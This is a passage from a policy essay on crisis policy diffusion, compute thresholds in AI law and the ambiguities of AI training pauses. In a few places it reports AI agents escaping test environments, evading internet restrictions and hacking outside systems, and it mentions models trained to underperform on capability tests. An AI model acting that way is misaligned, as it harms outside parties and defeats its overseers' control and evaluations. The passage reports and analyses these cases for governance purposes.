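- trialability, or how easily people can try it on a small scale first
- observability, or how easily others can see its results

Observability, unlike legibility, concerns a policy's results rather than breaches of it. A ban on building data centres is legible, but its effect on the danger from AI would be very hard to observe.

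Todd Makse and Craig Volden tested Rogers's ideas in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (2011). They used experts' ratings of 27 criminal-justice policies that spread among American states between 1973 and 2002 to estimate how each policy's attributes affected a state's likelihood of adopting it. Complexity affected adoption, as did relative advantage and compatibility. The attributes also affected how much states followed their neighbours and learned from earlier adopters.

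A complex policy can therefore still spread if it is clearly better than the existing one or resembles something officials already do. This fits the historical cases in which leaders chose elaborate but familiar plans. But criminal justice is unusual because voters have strong opinions about it and most states already have the police, courts and prisons to carry out a new law. Expert ratings are also less reliable if the experts know how a policy fared, because a law that 40 states have passed may look simpler in hindsight.

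### Public attention and re-election

In 2009, Sean Nicholson-Crotty argued that complexity matters most in combination with salience, or how much the public cares about an issue. Legislators normally have a good reason to wait, which is to see whether a policy works in other states. But if voters are demanding action and can easily understand the remedy, a legislator who waits may lose votes. Many states then adopt the policy almost at once, before anyone knows how well it works. A technical remedy spreads slowly even when the issue is prominent, because voters are less able to reward a legislator for it and legislators need experts to explain it.

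Menon and Mallinson (2022), in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, used a much larger database of state policies to test again whether public attention does less to speed up the adoption of complex policies, and confirmed that it does. Because a crisis draws attention to an issue, this is probably the closest that statistical research comes to the claim that crises favour simple proposals. But the result differed substantially between the collections of policies that make up the database, which suggests that it depends on the kind of policy.

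In separate work, Mallinson also reproduced the combined effect of salience and complexity, using a continuous measure of speed. He found preliminary evidence that clusters of policies spread faster than the average stand-alone policy. If simplicity means having few parts, this finding counts against the claim that simpler policies spread faster, though a cluster of related policies need not be hard to understand.

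Re-election has less support as an explanation for the pattern. In a study of criminal-justice policies, Boushey found that states were more likely to adopt popular "law and order" measures when crime was a salient national issue, but that the timing and competitiveness of state elections made no difference. Legislators may respond to public attention whether or not an election is near. He also found that states preferred policies that benefit powerful, popular groups or burden weak, marginalised ones. A pause on AI training would burden some of the world's richest companies, so this evidence suggests it would be difficult to spread, however simple it was.

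### Policy outbreaks

Graeme Boushey's 2010 book compared the sudden spread of some policies to outbreaks of disease. A disease can pass from person to person, or many people can fall ill at once because they drank from the same well. Similarly, a policy can spread because states copy each other or because they all respond to the same outside event, such as a disaster or an offer of federal money.

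Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, estimated how much each process contributed to the spread of 81 policies. Let F be the share of a policy's eventual adopters that have already adopted it. In the model he used, F grows at the rate

dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 − F).

The number a measures outside influence, which stays constant over time. The number b measures copying, which becomes stronger as more states adopt the policy. The last factor slows growth as fewer states are left to adopt the policy. Boushey used four policies as illustrations, and the times in the last column follow from his estimates.

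| Policy | Outside influence (a) | Copying (b) | Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber Alert | 0.00 | 3.01 | about 1.5 years |
| Compulsory motorcycle helmets | 0.31 | 0.96 | about 2.6 years |
| Charter schools | 0.02 | 0.63 | about 6.5 years |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 0.01 | 0.19 | about 19 years |

Boushey argues that policies to protect children, such as Amber Alerts (public broadcasts about abducted children), spread quickly because they are salient, easy to understand and popular. Helmet laws also spread quickly, but because the federal government tied highway funding to them.

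The figures for smoking bans are imprecise, but nobody disputes that these laws spread slowly. A rule against smoking in restaurants is easy to understand, and any customer can see someone breaking it. An Amber Alert system is more complicated, since police have to decide which cases qualify and broadcasters have to be ready to interrupt their programmes. If simplicity were the main influence, smoking bans should have spread at least as fast as Amber Alerts. But Amber Alerts had almost no organised opponents, while smoking bans faced opposition from the tobacco industry, which had money and lobbyists, as AI companies do.

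Boushey's average value of b was about 1.3 for eight child-welfare policies and 0.27 for five policies on licensing professions. With so few policies, and no statistically significant differences between the four fields he compared, the low average is only weak evidence against licensing. It may also be a poor guide to AI, because licensing an AI company after a disaster would attract much more attention than licensing a hairdresser does.

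Boushey included only policies that at least ten states had adopted. Although the sample includes states that failed to act, it leaves out proposals that failed nearly everywhere. It can therefore show which successful policies spread fastest, but not whether simple proposals succeed more often.

Preparation is again a rival explanation. Boushey notes that laws on reporting child abuse spread because a professional network circulated a model law. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes how interest groups have run state-by-state campaigns since the women's suffrage movement, and gives the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council as a modern example.

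### Copying in the first weeks of the pandemic

Most of these state policies spread in ordinary years. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers governments in an acute crisis. It records 138 decisions to close schools, close workplaces, cancel public events, restrict movement or run information campaigns nationwide, made between 15 January and 30 March 2020 in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

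Within two weeks in March, almost 80 percent of the countries adopted the same four measures, although they differed in age structure, hospital capacity and how far the virus had spread. A country's rate of adopting a measure rose by about 32 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 54) for each country in its region that had already adopted it. Three earlier adopters would therefore more than double the rate (1.32³ ≈ 2.3). A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption.

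More democratic countries were slower to act. Each extra point on a 0-to-100 democracy scale lowered the rate of adoption by about 6 percent, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Democracies were also more sensitive to what nearby countries did.

Neighbouring countries may act together because the same danger reaches them at the same time, which is hard to distinguish from copying. Sebhatu and colleagues tried to separate the two by controlling for deaths and checking that the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic did not explain the result. Adoption by nearby countries also had a stronger effect than adoption across the whole OECD, as one would expect if governments copy their neighbours. But governments in one region might also have acted together because they all expected to be in Italy's position soon.

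All the measures in the study could be announced in a sentence, so there are no complex alternatives to compare them with. Still, being simple was not enough to make a measure spread. Closing public transport is as easy to describe as closing schools, yet only nine of the countries did it nationwide.

A measure's popularity did not show that it worked, either. Bans on mass gatherings were among the most common measures, but a widely cited simulation by Imperial College London, published on 16 March, suggested that they would have relatively little effect on deaths.

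If governments respond to an AI disaster in the same way, the first few to act could greatly influence the rest. That would help whichever policy they chose, whether a pause or a licensing law that others could copy.

### How often disasters change policy

Governments may also do nothing new. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues examined whether natural disasters lead countries to improve their policies on disaster risk. They studied 85 countries that had rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. They tested whether a country's average rating rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 if disasters in the first period had been more frequent or severe than usual for that country.

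The study found no general relationship between disasters and policy change. Its many estimates used the number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses, and compared these with averages over 10 to 40 years. The average estimate was slightly negative, and only six estimates were statistically significant. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which led to the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile, which also suffered exceptional economic losses, reported one of the largest improvements.

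The study also shows why base rates matter. Most of the countries, 63 of 85, reported improvement over the period, so a researcher who had looked only at those with severe disasters might have seen that most improved and concluded, without good evidence, that disasters lead to reform. The same doubt applies to the closing chapter by Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in which 13 of 14 crises led to some change, because it has no comparison group of governments without a crisis.

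Self-reported ratings are a crude measure, and officials may have interpreted the scale differently. An average of 22 activities could also hide one important new law. A rare event can transform policy in one country without affecting the average, so the study does not show that shocks never matter. Nohrstedt and colleagues also note that they may have missed other factors that obscured a relationship. Still, the result is a reason not to plan for an AI disaster on the assumption that governments will respond with major reforms of any kind.

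The two studies measured different things, so this finding is compatible with the rush of measures in March 2020. Governments closed schools to deal with a danger that was already spreading, whereas preparing for the next flood is a slower reform that competes for money with rebuilding after the last one.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of this research directly tests whether crises favour simple proposals. No published study, including those from 2022 to 2026, appears to relate the length or complexity of bills to whether they pass in an emergency.

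That comparison requires four passage rates, those of simple and complex bills in crises and in ordinary times. Suppose that 10 percent of simple bills and 5 percent of complex ones normally pass. If a crisis raised these rates to 40 and 20 percent, it would have helped both kinds in equal proportion, and simple bills would still be twice as likely to pass. If the rates rose to 40 and 8 percent instead, the crisis would have favoured simple bills. Evidence that simple policies do better in general is consistent with both possibilities.

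Research on salience comes closest to answering the question because it examines whether public attention helps simple policies more than complex ones. But attention is only one part of a crisis, and a state legislature may spend months on a prominent issue without the urgency or uncertainty of an emergency. These studies also mostly measure how hard a policy is to understand, not how long its text is or how many new institutions or procedures it needs.

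Congress publishes the text of its bills, most of which fail, so a researcher could collect every relevant bill from the months after a shock and from a calm period. Length would be easy to measure. To separate the effects of simplicity and preparation, the researcher could search earlier bills for the same passages and record how much of each bill was written before the crisis. It would be harder to account for powerful sponsors, who may get both long and short bills passed.

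### From American states to rival powers

These findings apply best to governments that resemble American states. If a disaster led one state to regulate AI companies, the evidence suggests that other states would follow sooner if the public cared about the issue, the law was easy to understand and a model text was available. The same might apply to allied countries with similar legal systems, although Sebhatu and colleagues studied only a few weeks of one crisis.

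A treaty between rival powers differs from a state law or a school closure because it needs each party's consent. A state can copy its neighbour's law without asking anyone, and a country that closes its schools slows infection at home whatever others do. A treaty may also have only two parties that matter, in which case neither has many earlier adopters to follow.

Adoption by one side could even make the other less likely to act. If the United States paused AI training on its own, China might pause too, or it might keep training to catch up. The second response would be the opposite of the effect Sebhatu and colleagues found. A rival's decision might also depend on whether it could verify the pause. The inspections needed for that would make the agreement more complex, as the measurement protocol did for the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

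## Compute thresholds as a one-number rule for AI

A government that wanted a one-number rule for AI quickly could copy an existing one. The European Union and three American states already use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. A company whose model crosses their thresholds has to test, report or publish. In a crisis, a government might want to use the same number to stop the company from building the model at all.

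### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter.

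Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the American states' 10^26.

Someone who knows what hardware a company used can check such a figure. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they need about 69 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But many companies publish neither set of numbers, so outsiders have to guess. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction.

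What counts as training is less obvious. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would count every computation that could have changed a model's output, which could include the work of a second model that wrote some of the training text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) instead adds up the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

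### Why it appeals to a government in a hurry

A company has to decide roughly how much compute it will use before it reserves the chips, so a government can learn the planned amount before the model exists. SB 53 covers a company as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train past the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that crossing a threshold could also trigger an audit before training begins. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of.

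Large training runs are also hard to hide. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 16,000 chips about six months, and those chips draw roughly 20 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A start-up with a few hundred chips can tell without a lawyer whether the law covers it.

A neighbour can't tell what a data centre is computing by looking at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on companies' self-reported figures, and that none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check them.

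### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | October 2023 to January 2025 |
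| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large companies | Governor signed it in July 2026 |

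In the EU, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can also impose the duties for systemic-risk models on a model below the threshold.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most duties in California apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller companies above the compute threshold still have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

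New York changed its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement that kept the 10^26 threshold but used California's revenue test to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes one remaining difference from California's law: companies must disclose incidents within 72 hours.

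President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, his later order on frontier models set up a voluntary system without a compute threshold and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. Posner and Vermeule would expect this kind of delegation in a crisis.

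The state laws went through ordinary legislative sessions, so they are weak evidence of what hurried governments adopt. They are also far from one-number rules, since most of their text is a long list of duties and the number determines which companies must comply.

### A line that forbids

None of these laws prohibits training a model above a certain size, but proposals for international agreements often would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals and separates limits that companies may not exceed from lower thresholds that trigger licensing or monitoring. Only four of the proposals give numbers, and their upper limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's draft agreement between the United States and China sets its limit at 10^24, which would have prohibited training Llama 3.1, a model that took almost 40 times as much compute.

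*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines the two kinds of limit. Developers of models above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Governments would have to ban the development, possession and use of models above 10^24 FLOP. Applied today, the ban would mean withdrawing models that people already use, including some that anyone can download.

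The same figure can also mean different things, so a minister who has heard only the number doesn't know what she is agreeing to. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the 10^25 limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues as a prohibition, but at one point they write that crossing such a line would trigger "higher scrutiny". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, also draws a line at 10^25.

If the threshold for a reporting rule is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. If the threshold for a ban is too low, the ban stops useful models, and if it is too high, the ban misses dangerous ones. Companies also have much more reason to look for a way around a ban, since few would redesign a valuable model to avoid publishing a report. Goodhart's law is therefore a bigger problem for a ban than for a reporting rule.

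### How the number ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that efficiency improves g-fold each year and that some capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. After t years it needs 10^26/g^t. Setting this equal to 10^25 gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

| Yearly improvement (g) | The compute needed halves every | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
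| 1.7 | 16 months | 4.4 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 |

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses the 16-month figure to argue that SB 53 will need repeated updates. That rate is probably too slow for current models, since OpenAI obtained the same figure in 2020 from image-recognition systems. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which puts g between about 1.8 and 5.3. Some later estimates of g are around 6 or higher. Researchers disagree partly because the answer depends on which abilities they measure, and because some improvements help large models more than small ones.

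Meanwhile, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Mondaq's article on Illinois says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes too strict, because it covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and too lax, because it misses new models that match today's best with less compute. People who want a law to cover only the leading companies will want to raise the threshold, while those who worry about a particular dangerous capability will want to lower it, as governments are expected to do under Miotti's treaty.

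This disagreement has already reached Congress. Anthropic has written a draft federal bill, and David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected that its 10^25 compute threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). But under the framework behind the bill, the rules would apply only to companies that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). If the bill keeps those tests, a start-up below both limits would be exempt however much compute it used.

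### Capability that training compute misses

A more capable model may have used less training compute than a weaker one, even when the same company released both in the same year. OpenAI doesn't publish its figures, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. The case shows that ranking models by compute can fail for a while, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, since Epoch expected later models to use more of it again.

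SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but no such law counts inference, the compute used to run a model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 therefore takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning would take a thousand times as much. Reasoning models often give better answers when they reason for longer, but this doesn't change their training compute. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model to do research, perhaps on its successor.

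*Beyond Training* (2026) found that every regime it compared bases its duties on training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. SB 53 comes close, since large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but this applies only to models whose training compute exceeded the threshold.

Distillation creates another gap, because a small model trained on a large model's outputs can gain much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The first version of New York's law also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. In Mondaq's account of the final version, the definition of a frontier model includes only the 10^26 threshold.

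### A first filter that someone updates

Defenders of thresholds generally accept that they are crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, calls for "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. *Beyond Training* likewise considers thresholds useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but not for governing what happens after training.

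In rough terms, SB 53 uses a compute threshold to select companies, then requires the large ones to define which capabilities would make a model dangerous and explain what they will do about them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. For that purpose, missing a few models does less damage than it would under a ban. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further laws.

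Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could decide how far to move it by giving new models a broad set of capability tests. If a new model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP performed as well as last year's 10^26 FLOP model, the panel would lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25, or further to leave a margin for error. Because the tests only measure how much efficiency has improved, they don't have to detect every danger.

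This reply depends on someone having the power to change the rule. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year. The law will change only if the legislature acts on those recommendations, although Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes it as "designed to evolve".

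### Other triggers

A law could use the cost of training instead. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models whose training required 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to another California Assembly analysis. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. At $1.40 an hour, the same training would cost about $97 million, and the bill would not have covered an identical model.

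Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed lighter duties.

Revenue is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts. It shows which companies can afford to comply, but doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would fall below a revenue threshold. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would cover that start-up, although accountants could disagree about what counts as AI research.

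Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they need skilled staff and access to unreleased models, and a company might train a model to do badly on them. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

A government could also limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research. AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70 percent might serve outside customers and 25 percent go to safety research that the company publishes, leaving only 5 percent for making models more capable. A company could not escape such a limit by training a smaller model or letting its models reason for longer, since all its chips count. But this limit would also loosen over time. If a company doubled its total compute every year, 5 percent of it would exceed everything the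 company has today after about 4.3 years. Someone would also have to check how the chips were used, whereas a company can report its training compute as a single number.

### Compute as a proxy

The experience with banks and the pandemic suggests judging a number by how closely it tracks the harm, whether it is harder to evade than to meet, and whether anyone will revise it in time. Compute tracks capability fairly closely among models that companies trained in similar ways at about the same time, but it tracks harm less closely. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Training compute could help identify models capable of this, but not which company had isolated its tests badly. Newsom's advisers have proposed letting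 California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which would apply more directly to that kind of failure.

A company that wants to build the most capable model in the world will find a compute threshold hard to evade, because building such a model has so far usually taken an enormous amount of compute. A company content to be a year or two behind can evade it much more easily, by distilling a leader's model or waiting for better methods. A threshold is therefore better at catching the first model with a dangerous capability than at catching later models with the same capability. This weakness is tolerable in a reporting law, since the first model gives the government a warning and some time to respond.

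A ban must also stop later models, so the compute limit it needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. If g is between 3 and 6, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need between about 4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 in six months. Someone drafting a six-month pause could allow for this by setting the limit below 4 × 10^25 from the start. Over five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 243 to 7,776, so a limit low enough to be safe at the end would prohibit a great many harmless models at the beginning.

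## What a short AI pause text leaves unsettled

The drafters of a pause can name a model instead of choosing a numerical threshold. In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause "for at least 6 months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus.

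No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. In December, Google announced a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most tests. By then the US government had begun to require reports on the largest training runs, but it did not stop any. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still considered the letter premature in September 2026. His reasoning, as Ball (2026) summarises it in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, is that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones.

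The letter's demand is easy to understand, but a company would have struggled to apply it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a competitor could not tell how much computation would make its own model "more powerful". The competitor could test its model's abilities only after training it, when it would already have broken the pause. This problem would matter much more in a law than it did in an appeal meant to start a debate. A limit in FLOP, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would be clearer but have the weaknesses of any compute threshold.

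### From a sentence to a rule

Drafters must first decide which activity to pause. Developers pre-train a model on enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its general abilities, and then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods. If a law paused only pre-training, companies could keep improving the models they already had, but if it paused every change to a model, a company could not retrain one that had started helping people make weapons. Drafters could exempt safety work, but someone would have to decide what counts, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.

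The law must also specify who has to stop. If it covers only today's leading developers, a newcomer can rent the same chips from a cloud company. Covering everyone with enough chips would include universities and armed forces, and governments will probably want to exempt their own military. The law can't bind foreign developers without a treaty, such as the one MIRI has drafted.

A fixed end date is easy to write, but training resumes on that date whether or not anything has become safer. A condition such as "until the risks are under control" avoids this, but it needs a test and someone to judge the result.

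Withdrawing existing models would cut off customers, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But a company allowed to keep using its models could have them help design new ones. The drafters could forbid this, but inspectors would then have to find out what the company's staff were asking the models to do.

### What companies meant by "pause" in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work twice.

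| Company and month | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, customer products | New security and safety requirements in place |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks | Other reinforcement learning | New monitoring, and manual review of some tasks |
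| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work with less capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress by January |

OpenAI's August pause consisted of several pauses with different end dates. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, so the halt covered using models as well as training them. OpenAI then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over by 18 August, but the largest planned run was still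 on hold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this run restarted ten days later, while the company continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

The September pause was broader and its wording less clear. After an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a pause on all training of those models. But "with tool-use" could also apply to "training", and then pre-training, which involves no tools, could have continued. OpenAI's employees could ask their managers which reading was right. If a legislature had enacted the same wording, companies could have relied on the narrower reading until a court rejected it.

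Anthropic stopped training on particular reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review and others needed an updated monitoring system. The company had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after Claude models broke into real computer systems during such tests. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that neither company fully paused, and that at about the same time Anthropic released a new model, which had probably finished training earlier.

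According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The halt to risky environments probably overlapped with that statement, and the two can be consistent only because "pause" meant something different in each.

### A delay that outsiders cannot check

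On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give the company time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which is how Eadicicco (2026) reported the same essay in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

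Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that during the pause the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

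Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents show both the plan and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pre-training and been about to use its chips for something else anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real is that Anthropic had disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A law could require a similar declaration from every company, but someone would still have to investigate the false ones.

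The effect of a pause depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on how long the pause lasts. METR, a research organisation that examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a complete six-week halt would now prevent as much progress on those tasks as a twelve-week halt would have then. A period that legislators draft today may therefore be too long or too short by the time a crisis comes.

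### Two alternatives to stopping

Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. To control the pace, he prefers to block the training or use of models above capability thresholds set by a regulator, unless safety has improved to match.

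He would limit self-improvement with a short pause for every major new model. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more powerful model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The rule has a clear trigger and length, and it does not restrict customers. But safety and security work is exempt, so someone has to separate it from research on making models more capable. As techtrenches.dev notes, the company does this itself.

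The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people can monitor what its models are doing. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

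To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of N tokens a total probability of P, then

perplexity = (1/P)^(1/N).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. Suppose two models give the same passage a probability of e^(−2000), but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first has a perplexity of e^2, or about 7.4, and the second e^1.6, or about 5.0, although they predict the passage equally well.

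Companies could solve that problem by measuring per character instead of per token. They would also need to agree on a passage and keep it secret, because a model can memorise text it has trained on. Using perplexity to set a limit relative to people seems harder. Researchers found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which were far less capable than people in most other ways. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would therefore have to depend mostly on OpenAI's other evaluations, and OpenAI has not said how to combine them.

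### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also make them run only approved models, for example by building a model's weights into the chip.

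Inference-only chips would move much of the work from inspectors to the chip industry. Nobody could practically use such a chip for training, so inspectors would not have to keep checking how it was used. The industry is also unusually easy to control. Even the Dutch company that makes its most important machines relies on a single German company for their mirrors.

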